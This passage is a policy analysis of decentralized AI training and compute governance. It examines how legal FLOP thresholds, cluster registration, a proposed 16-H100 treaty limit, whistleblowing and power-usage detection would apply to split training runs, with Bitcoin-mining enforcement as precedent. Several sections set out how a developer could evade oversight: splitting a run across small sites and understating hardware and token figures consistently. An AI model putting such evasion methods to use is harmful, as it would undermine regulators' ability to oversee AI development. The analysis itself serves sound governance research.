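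Regulators should also measure decentralized training against legal compute thresholds rather than against the frontier. Where a law sets a fixed threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, decentralized training reaches it before 2030 even on the slower trend. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so Covenant-72B used at least a 200th of the compute behind some very capable models. The rest of the difference in capability comes from data and methods, which spread more easily than chips.

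### Can anyone switch it off?

It isn't clear whom a government would order to stop a run like this. Bittensor's founding paper says contributors "can exist globally and anonymously". The software is public, and BlockEden.xyz reports that after Covenant AI walked out, other members restarted its three projects from the published code without a central operator.

Every large run so far has had someone who could at least interrupt it. In Gauntlet, the validator with the most tokens at stake provides the list of accepted contributors and the saved copies of the model that newcomers start from. All updates pass through storage run by one American company, Cloudflare. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said he was leaving because Steeves had cut off token payments to Covenant AI's projects and controlled the network despite its claims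 to the contrary. Steeves responded without addressing the allegations. If Dare is right, Steeves could stop the pay of everyone on the project.

Pluralis has even more control over its run. A single program controls which machines may join and can bar anyone who misbehaves. Pluralis ran machines in all seven stages, so it must have had every part of the model, although Avraham and colleagues say no one party ever holds the whole model.

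An order to any of these would probably delay a determined group rather than end its work. Contributors could move to another storage company or follow another validator. Covenant AI also published copies of its model during training under a license that lets anyone use them, so someone else could have continued the training if Covenant AI had stopped. An order issued after the finished model is online would come too late to stop the training.

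On the other hand, a regulator could see more of Covenant-72B's training than of any model's training inside a company. Contributors posted the location of their updates on the blockchain, along with the keys to read them. An official with an ordinary computer could have counted the contributors in each round, followed the model's progress and tested each saved copy for dangerous abilities before training finished. These records would not have included contributors' names and addresses, but the regulator might have been able to identify them through their Cloudflare accounts or through whoever sold or rented them their B200s.

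This openness comes from the organizers' choice to recruit strangers. A closed group could use the same compression without publishing anything, but it would have to supply all the chips itself, as a single developer with several sites does.

Supporters see the lack of an owner as the purpose of this kind of training. Pluralis Research's *A Third Path* argues that open AI today depends on rich companies giving their models away, which they could stop doing at any time. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks decentralized training could shift power from a few companies to a larger collective if it catches up with the frontier. For now the collective is small. Few people have the half a million dollars' worth of chips needed to take part, and the run that did admit consumer graphics cards had about as much computing power as five servers.

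Epoch AI draws the opposite lesson for governments, that these projects set a minimum size for the models that rules enforced through big data centers can reach. This gap hardly matters at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, because anyone can download better models that companies trained in the ordinary way. It would matter at 10^25 FLOP if the contributors were dispersed. Their 350 servers would together draw about 5 MW, as much as one small Bitcoin mine, but no building would need more than 14 kW.

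## What current laws would count

The AI laws now in force mostly set their thresholds per model, so splitting a training run doesn't change a developer's duties. They differ in who has to report and how well anyone can check the total compute.

### The example run

Suppose a developer trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, using H100s that run at 40% of their peak speed. In that time, each chip performs:

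10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 100 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The developer therefore needs:

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000 H100s

At half their peak speed, 23,000 would be enough, so this is a slightly cautious estimate.

An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and cooling raises that to about 1.4 kilowatts. At that rate, the run needs about 40 MW. OpenAI's ratio of 1.1 kilowatts per chip would give 32 MW, but its data centers probably include newer chips that do more computing per watt.

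Forty megawatts is an ordinary size for a Bitcoin mine, a little above CleanSpark's average. The developer could also use ten sites, each with 2,900 H100s and 4 MW of power.

| Law | What triggers it | One 40 MW site | Ten 4 MW sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model that took over 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | A model that took over 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered |
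| New York's RAISE Act | A frontier model from a company with over $500 million in revenue | Covered if the company is large enough | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A frontier model, much as in California | Covered | Covered |
| US order of 2023, model rule (revoked) | A model that took over 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered |
| US order of 2023, cluster rule (revoked) | One site capable of 10^20 FLOP/s | Not covered | Not covered |

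### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold of the laws in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model could pose "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company that provides such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla examined the threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

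The Act counts cumulative compute, so a developer can't get under the threshold by dividing a run into stages. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that an ordinary estimate of training compute includes only the final run of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage. The EU's total also includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. If a second company takes over a half-trained model, the Commission's guidance treats that company as a new provider once it adds more than a third of the original compute.

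Reinforcement learning makes total training compute harder to define. In INTELLECT-2, the machines that attempted tasks used four times as much compute as the trainer. A run with the same proportions and 3 × 10^25 FLOP on the trainer would use 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Erben and colleagues recommend counting everything that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, with a list of exceptions. The attempts would presumably count, because the trainer learns from them.

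Article 2 covers models based on where a company offers them, not where it trains them. A model trained in Kentucky is covered if the developer sells it in Europe. A run at HIVE's mine in Boden isn't covered merely because the chips are in Sweden, so a developer that never puts its model on the European market may have no obligations to the Commission.

Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. The example run passes 10^25 FLOP on its tenth day, so the provider must notify the Commission by day 24 at the latest. But a developer that has reserved 29,000 chips for 100 days knows before training starts that the model will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose that the developer notify the Commission when it commits the resources for pretraining, which would give officials a chance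 to ask about all ten sites while the chips were still running.

A decentralized run may have no obvious provider. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines the provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Covenant AI meets this definition for Covenant-72B. The model's training compute was above 10^23 FLOP, the figure the Commission's guidance uses to identify general-purpose models, but well below 10^25 FLOP, where stricter duties begin. If a network without an organizer released a larger model anonymously, the Commission would have to work out who the provider was.

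Providers must also keep records of a model's training compute, training time and energy use, and hand them over on request. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand these records, test models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are strong against companies the Commission already knows about.

### California, New York and Illinois

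California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to foundation models (models trained on broad data for many uses) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Goodwin (2025) says a "frontier developer" is anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. The word "initiated" could help the law cover decentralized training. Each contributor to a run like Covenant-72B does only a small part of the work, but Covenant AI initiated the run.

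The compute total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The definition doesn't depend on where the chips are or how many buildings they occupy. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and let employees raise concerns anonymously, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

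SB 53 is weak on verification because it doesn't require developers to tell the state how much compute a model took and leaves them to decide whether they have crossed the compute threshold. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped that requirement to answer opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million.

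GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as combining trust in companies' expertise with government powers to verify what they disclose. That is a sensible way to learn about risks at OpenAI or Anthropic, but it gives the state nothing to verify when a developer makes no disclosures.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade news site The Paypers. The state has already opened a register for them. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and covered models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A model would meet the bill's location test if one of the ten sites were at Lake Mariner, or if the developer trained it elsewhere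 and offered it to New Yorkers.

The revenue limits leave a gap for well-funded startups. Renting 29,000 H100s for 100 days takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed $2 per hour. A startup could pay for that with investors' money and still be exempt from New York's law and California's heavier duties because it earns almost nothing. For a covered company, New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 1% of that rental cost.

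Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. Illinois adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to a company's accounts could add up the bills from ten landlords or cloud providers.

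### Checking the developer's arithmetic

Erben and colleagues suggest checking a developer's declared figure by comparing the estimate from hardware with the one from parameters and tokens.

Suppose the example model has 1 trillion parameters and its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Calculating from the hardware records, with 29,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their peak, gives the same answer.

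If the developer described the model truthfully but reported only one of the ten sites, the regulator would know that hardware was missing. That site's 2,900 chips would have had to run at about 400% of their peak speed to train the model, which is impossible.

The comparison fails if the developer understates both sides by the same factor. If it reported one site and 1.7 trillion tokens, each figure would imply about 10^25 FLOP. The model might seem suspiciously good for that amount of training, but the developer could credit better methods, and recent progress would make that believable.

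Energy records provide a third estimate. The full run uses about 96,000 megawatt-hours and one site uses a tenth of that, so the developer would have to falsify those records too. A utility could contradict the falsified records, but only if the regulator knew which utilities to ask.

Even accurate records leave some uncertainty near the threshold. If the regulator knows the chip-hours but not how efficiently the chips ran, an assumed efficiency of 30% to 50% of peak puts the example run between 7.5 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. An EU official could tell that the run was well above the EU threshold of 10^25, but a California official couldn't be sure that it passed the state's threshold of 10^26.

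Finding an undeclared run requires different evidence. Erben and colleagues discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. A whistleblower can reveal a split run as easily as any other, because the engineers who combine the sites' work know that it is one model, though the landlords' employees probably don't. Monitoring large clusters is much less useful here, since none of the ten sites is large.

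### The cluster rule that lapsed

President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold for computing facilities that lasted until January 2025. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to make owners report the location and total computing power of any cluster that had a capacity of at least 10^20 FLOP/s and whose machines were in a single data center, connected by a network of more than 100 Gbps.

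The example run's 29,000 H100s have a theoretical maximum of 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, less than a third of the reporting threshold. The owner of the 40 MW site wouldn't have had to report it, so the developer had no reason to split the run. Each 4 MW site would have had less than 3% of the threshold speed.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would raise the network condition to more than 300 Gbps. The condition spared owners of ordinary data centers from filing reports, which made sense when training across slow links didn't work. That reasoning is weaker now that Decoupled DiLoCo has worked over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Four mines with 29,000 H100s each would together exceed 10^20 FLOP/s, but with links that slow they wouldn't have counted as one cluster under either the earlier condition or the draft.

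The order's model rule would still have required the developer to report the example run. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23 FLOP. The Commerce Department hadn't finalized the draft when President Trump revoked the order.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required data center operators to identify any customer that bought enough compute to train a covered model, according to Hyperdimensional. Each of the ten sites would have sold only a tenth of that amount. To cover all ten, a facility threshold would have to be far lower than the one in Biden's order. One current proposal would set it as low as 16 H100s.

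### What the bills in Congress would change

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which Congress has passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and all focus on developers. Hashim and colleagues mention no duties for clusters or the companies that host them.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original version, from July 2026, based duties on the developer's size, which avoids counting chips. That approach suits a small group of well-known companies, but a new developer with one very capable model might be too small to be covered.

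Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This could work against a company that wanted to sell its model openly, but it would do less about a developer that trained a model in secret and used it internally.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with a training run split across sites. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could ask for records from every site. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an input, so CAISI could presumably cap it however many data centers the developer used. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

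Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't start for 18 months, and the government can send evaluators only to companies it has identified.

### The threshold moves even if the law doesn't

All of this assumes that 10^26 FLOP is a useful threshold, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

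As backslashN points out, McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's compute totals include reinforcement learning and that many of the models took "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP. A developer could therefore release a model that advanced the frontier without qualifying as a frontier developer under California law.

A threshold goes out of date sooner when methods improve faster. The estimate that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months implies a gain of 2.5 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about six times a year. The table applies both rates to the example run to show how much compute a developer would need to train an equally capable model later.

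| Years later | At 2.5 times a year | At six times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP, 40 MW | 10^26 FLOP, 40 MW |
| 1 | 4 × 10^25 FLOP, 16 MW | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 7 MW |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 6 MW | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 1 MW |
| 3 | 6 × 10^24 FLOP, 2.5 MW | 5 × 10^23 FLOP, 0.2 MW |

At the slower rate, the model drops below the EU's threshold after two and a half years. At the faster rate, this takes about 15 months, and after three years a large office's power supply is enough to power the run without splitting it.

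## A proposal to register every cluster above 16 H100s

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, have drafted a treaty that would require governments to register and monitor every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The facility threshold in President Biden's 2023 order was about 6,000 times higher.

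*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone from developing an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a new technical body would run the inspections. The halt could last for decades.

Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. This limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that much compute to train. People could keep using larger existing models, but could not train any of them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

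Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, training would be legal but monitored. A developer would have to show the technical body all its code and data in advance and use only approved methods. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the training site, and the technical body could pause it if the model looked dangerous. Below 10^22 FLOP, training would be unrestricted.

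Clusters above the 16-chip limit would have to be in declared facilities. Their owners would still own the chips, but might have to move smaller clusters into a larger data center and use them remotely. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show whether anyone was using the chips for banned training. If inspectors couldn't tell, the facility would have to switch the chips off.

### Why 16?

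The limit on clusters follows from the limit on training. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at half their peak speed and use 8-bit precision, which makes an H100 twice as fast as it is at 16-bit. Sixteen of them then perform:

16 × 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At that speed, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24, or four years at 16-bit precision. An unregistered cluster could therefore enter the monitored range, but it would be too slow to be much use for banned training.

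| H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | When all clusters above this size should be registered |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

A lower limit would start to affect ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find 10,000 chips in one place, are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 would be hard to find.

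The schedule in the table, which comes from an appendix, contradicts the treaty's text. The treaty gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, while the appendix has a more believable schedule that allows two years for the smallest clusters.

The limit would also go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, so the limit would have to fall just as fast to offer the same protection. The November 2025 limit of 16 H100-equivalents should already be about five, and by late 2028 it would be less than one chip. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible.

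The proposal would therefore also restrict research, including work on better training algorithms, more efficient chips and distributed training outside monitored facilities. These restrictions would probably cover Google's work on Decoupled DiLoCo. The closest American precedent is a law that makes some nuclear research secret from the moment it exists, and the courts have never settled whether the law is constitutional.

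### Can a developer get under it?

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that a developer could stay under even this limit by splitting a training run across smaller clusters, with hardware costing less than $2 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP but about $3.8 billion for one of 10^26. Rahman also works at MIRI, so the warning comes from the side that supports the treaty.

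The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates far beyond existing experiments. Rahman fitted its efficiency losses to experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. Rahman considers it well established that split runs can exceed the legal thresholds, but says the exact figures are very uncertain above 10^26.

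The estimate for 10^24 FLOP is easier to believe, because Covenant-72B has already reached about half of that. It is also more worrying for the treaty, because many small companies could afford $2 million. Almost no one could afford the $3.8 billion for the larger run, and the resulting model would be only about as good as one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data center.

### Counting memory as well as speed

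According to Rahman, every cluster threshold proposed or enacted so far has counted only computing speed. But a site's memory determines how large a model it can hold during training, and some chips have much more memory for their speed than others. Rahman therefore recommends registering any cluster that has either more computing speed than 16 H100s or more memory than their combined 1,280 gigabytes (GB).

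Google's researchers count 12 bytes per parameter, so 1,280 GB would hold a model of about 107 billion parameters. Rahman allows slightly more memory per parameter and gets 91 billion, compared with 240 billion under a limit on speed alone. A developer staying below both limits could train a smaller model for longer, which wastes compute, or divide each copy of the model among several sites, which slows training. Rahman estimates that matching the quality of a model trained under the speed limit alone would take about five times as many sites, and that a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 50% more.

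A 50% higher price won't stop a determined developer. The extra sites may matter more, because each one needs a lease, a delivery and someone to look after it. But a 91-billion-parameter model is still larger than Covenant-72B, and small models keep improving.

Rahman says the memory limit would spare ordinary research machines and standard servers. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB and would be exempt, but a server with eight of the newer B200s has about 1,536 GB (192 GB per chip) and would have to be registered.

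### More sites, more people who could talk

A developer with one data center can keep the work to a small team. Hundreds of sites require many more people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them could report the project. If each of n people has a probability p of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person involved has a 1% chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report is about 10% with ten people and 95% with 300. The risk grows with the length of the training run, so a developer who saves money by using fewer chips over two years also has to keep the project secret for that long.

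This calculation somewhat overstates how effective whistleblowing would be, because it assumes that everyone involved knows what they are part of. A technician who installs one small server sees nothing illegal. Only people who work on several sites or on the model itself can expose the run, and there may be only a few of them.

Rahman wants a reward program for reporting unauthorized training runs, modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rahman says the Senate has passed, would do the same for informants who report illegal chip exports.

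A reward of 10% to 30% of the fine is small if the fine is small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so an informant would get at most $300,000, which is not much for an engineer who may never work in the industry again. The same share of the EU's maximum fine would be at least €1.5 million.

The draft treaty relies more on protecting informants than on paying them. It would ban retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, and offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher and colleagues considered payments but worried that governments would see them as bribes to betray one's country.

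### Inspections and financial records

Under the treaty, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the coalition's decision. In the meantime, officials from another member country could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Rahman expects the records and equipment at one inspected site to lead investigators to others. Because a training run can continue after losing a site, Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time. Even then, finding a small cluster might not prove that it belonged to a larger run.

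Each country would have to accept at most 20 of these inspections a year, and the coalition's council would have to approve each one unanimously. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but it would also give the country time. National authorities could still inspect private companies at home as often as their own laws allowed.

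Rahman suggests that regulators audit organizations suspected of buying compute secretly, much as banking authorities look for transactions split up to avoid reporting requirements. A private company would find it hard to hide the purchase of hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI hardware, but a $2 million order would not stand out. Financial records are therefore least useful at 10^24 FLOP, where the treaty's ban begins.

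### Strong and weak measures

Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work against states and against private groups, including companies. The ratings are judgments, not results from the simulation. A chip registry is an official record of who owns each chip, here combined with a technical check of where the chip is.

| Measure | Recommended? | Against states | Against private groups | Burden on everyone else |
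|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry plus location checks | Yes | Medium | High | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Low | High | Very low |
| Registering clusters by memory | Yes | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Yes | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | No | Low | High | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | No | Very low | Very low | Medium |

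None of the six rates high against a state. Companies have to buy chips on the open market and employ people who can quit, while a government can put a project on a military base and threaten anyone who talks.

MIRI's researchers disagree about whistleblowers. Rahman gives them a low rating for detecting cheating by states because one country's program can't easily reach insiders in another. Scher and colleagues consider them very useful for this purpose, since even a secret state project needs many people and foreign inspectors have few other ways to learn about it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which assumes that the cheaters are well-resourced states, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also expect whistleblower programs to be effective. An informant could expose a state project, but a regulator shouldn't count on one, so Rahman's rating is the safer basis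 for planning.

### The rule applied to Covenant-72B

A typical Covenant-72B contributor had at least eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, which is just over the 16-H100 limit. With seven B200s, the server would fall just below that limit on speed, but its 1,344 GB of memory would still exceed Rahman's memory limit.

Most of these servers were probably in commercial data centers, which would have to register anyway because they hold far more than 16 H100-equivalents. The treaty also treats chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", so the roughly 160 chips in the run would count as one cluster of about 360 H100-equivalents. This definition closes the legal gap for split runs, but officials could apply it only if they knew the sites were working together.

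Covenant-72B's training run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the treaty's ban threshold but well inside the monitored range. The treaty requires inspectors at the training facility, but this run had no single facility. Anonymous participants could hardly have joined if American and Chinese officials had been checking each site, so the treaty would in practice have prevented the run.

The treaty would probably have prevented Pluralis's run as well. The network had only about 40 H100-equivalents, but read literally, the treaty would have required the owners to move their consumer graphics cards into a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues want to leave hobbyists alone, so they would need an exception for cases like this. A large enough group of hobbyists could then use it to train a bigger model.

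### Who would have to register?

Nobody seems to have counted the clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. About six million H100-equivalents are outside the five biggest owners. If 1% of those were in separate servers the size of a Covenant-72B contributor's, there would be more than 3,000 small clusters to register. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities.

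Scher and colleagues reply that most chips are in relatively few large facilities, so registering those first would quickly bring most of the world's AI compute under supervision. Governments could also buy chips from small owners or offer them cheap electricity in a monitored data center. This answers the concern about the number of chips, but governments would still have to reach many small owners, who matter because a training run can be split across their clusters.

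Privacy is a further objection. Foreign inspectors would see companies' code and training data, which may include medical or banking records. The treaty would limit inspectors to supervised access and forbid them to take data away. Governments would also interview AI researchers and track where they worked. This is intrusive, but feasible because the leading companies employ around 5,000 researchers.

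Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers. They reply that without a treaty, a private company might build superintelligence controlled by one to ten people, which would be a greater threat to freedom. This argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is a realistic prospect.

### Countries that don't sign

Countries outside the treaty could keep training, but MIRI argues that they would struggle to get the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines needed to produce them. Members would refuse to sell chips to outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually wear out. Countries that joined could use the coalition's supervised chips. The treaty would allow sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military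 strikes against a country that tried to build superintelligence anyway.

Control over chips is a strong argument where a project needs tens of thousands of them, but a weaker one for small projects, since 100 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in about four months. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 FLOP to leave a safety margin, so by their account one such run abroad wouldn't be a disaster, but the margin shrinks as algorithms improve. The nuclear precedent is also mixed, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

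### Does anyone want this treaty?

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. MIRI answers that policies often lack political will until it suddenly appears, and that a crisis or near miss could change governments' minds. In the meantime, it proposes smaller steps, such as tracking chips at home and having the United States and China tell each other about major training runs in advance.

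Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near has little reason to accept the research ban or the 10^24 FLOP limit. Counting memory, paying whistleblowers and auditing suspicious purchases would be useful under any threshold. For existing laws, the two-year calculation gives a registration limit of 160 H100-equivalents under the EU's threshold and 1,600, or just under 2 MW, under California's. A limit of 1,600 would cover all ten sites in the example run, which have 2,900 H100s each, but would cover none if the developer used 100 sites with 570 each.

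## Finding hidden computing by its electricity and heat

A register lists only the clusters that owners report, so a government would have to search for the ones being run in secret. Police and utilities already have years of practice finding hidden Bitcoin mines, because several countries ban or restrict mining. Mining machines can't train AI, but like AI servers they draw a lot of power around the clock, turn all of it into heat and make a lot of noise.

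### China's missing miners

China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. It had 69.3% of the world's mining in early 2020 (Fortune, 2021) and still had about half just before the ban (The Block, *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*).

The best record of what happened next is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), which measures mining in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second. China's reported mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped back to 30.47 EH/s in September, or 22.29% of the world total. In January 2022 its share was 21.11%, second only to the United States.

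The zero was almost certainly false. The Cambridge researchers get their location data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the reward. A miner who connects to the pool through another country appears to be in that country. The same data put 3.06% of the world's mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, where the researchers know of no significant mines. They also doubt that anyone could have built so many hidden mines in China within a month. More likely, many miners kept mining and hid their location until they felt safe.

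The ban cut worldwide mining to 57 EH/s in late June, and mining took until December to return to roughly its old level of 190 EH/s or more. If China had half of the world's mining before the ban, about two-thirds of its mining had closed or moved abroad by September.

Outsiders can make this calculation only because Bitcoin's public record shows how fast the world's miners are guessing combined. AI training has no such public total, so a government that banned it could not tell from outside how much was still happening.

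Four years after the ban, China had 14.06% of the world's mining, or 145 EH/s, according to an estimate by the mining company Luxor that Bitcoin News reported. If the machines use 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses, as recent models do, they draw about 3,000 to 4,000 MW, enough to run more than two million H100s. According to the Cambridge researchers, underground mining survived partly by using small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. Some local officials may also know about the mines and tolerate them, so the figure doesn't prove that China can't find them.

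### Malaysia's stolen electricity

Bitcoin mining is legal in Malaysia if the miner pays for the electricity and the taxes, so the authorities are looking for miners who steal power. Tenaga Nasional, the national utility, found 13,827 premises that had stolen power for mining between 2020 and August 2025, at a cost of at least 4.57 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion), according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). The utility has responded with smart-meter monitoring and a database of suspects.

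Malaysian police fly drones with thermal cameras over shops and abandoned houses to look for unexpected heat, and officers carry sensors that detect irregular power use. Some neighbors have also reported strange bird noises, which turned out to be recordings that miners played to cover the sound of their machines (The Star, *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid*, 2025).

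Between 2022 and May 2026, Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That is about 25 machines per raid. They arrested 629 people over the same period, as The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) also reports. That is about one arrest for every five raids, so finding a site evidently doesn't mean finding whoever is behind it.

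The raids haven't ended the theft. In May 2026 a deputy minister put the losses at 700 million ringgit a year (The Edge, *Bitcoin mining power theft costs nation RM700 mil a year*, 2026), only slightly below the average of about 800 million for 2020 to 2025. At an assumed price of 0.50 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the thieves are using about 160 MW, enough for four training runs like the 10^26 FLOP example.

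### Iran's unknown total

Iran licenses some mines, but in 2021 about 85% of its mining was unlicensed. Fortune reports that the 50 licensed centers used 209 MW. If the 85% is a share of electricity use, all mining in Iran used about 1,400 MW.

By March 2025, Iran's state electricity company, Tavanir, had seized more than 240,000 machines in three years, which together drew about 800 MW. One of its officials estimated that 700,000 illegal machines were still running and using about 2,000 MW, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown*. By these figures, the raids had caught about a quarter of the machines, and illegal mining was using more power than in 2021.

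The total is very uncertain, though. WANA, an Iranian news agency, reported that the head of Tehran Province's electricity distributor counted 427,000 active machines using 1,400 MW. Tavanir later estimated more than 900,000, based on a 2,400 MW fall in national electricity demand during an internet outage in the 2025 conflict with Israel, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025). Mining machines can't earn anything without a connection, so an outage is a useful way to estimate how much electricity they use. But a war also closes offices and factories, which would reduce demand too.

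Cambridge's location data were no better. They put Iran at 0.23 EH/s in January 2022, which fewer than 20,000 machines could produce even if they were old. Tavanir seized 12 times that many over roughly the next three years. Some may have arrived after January 2022, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

Iranian investigators find illegal crypto mines by looking for high electricity use and surveillance cameras at buildings that are supposed to be empty. In Ahvaz, they found 108 machines in an abandoned factory. The mine had caused voltage drops, and neighbors had complained about them. Tavanir, the state power company, pays up to 200 million tomans (about $2,300) for a tip. Combs (2026) reports in *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* that the authorities were still advertising rewards in June 2026.

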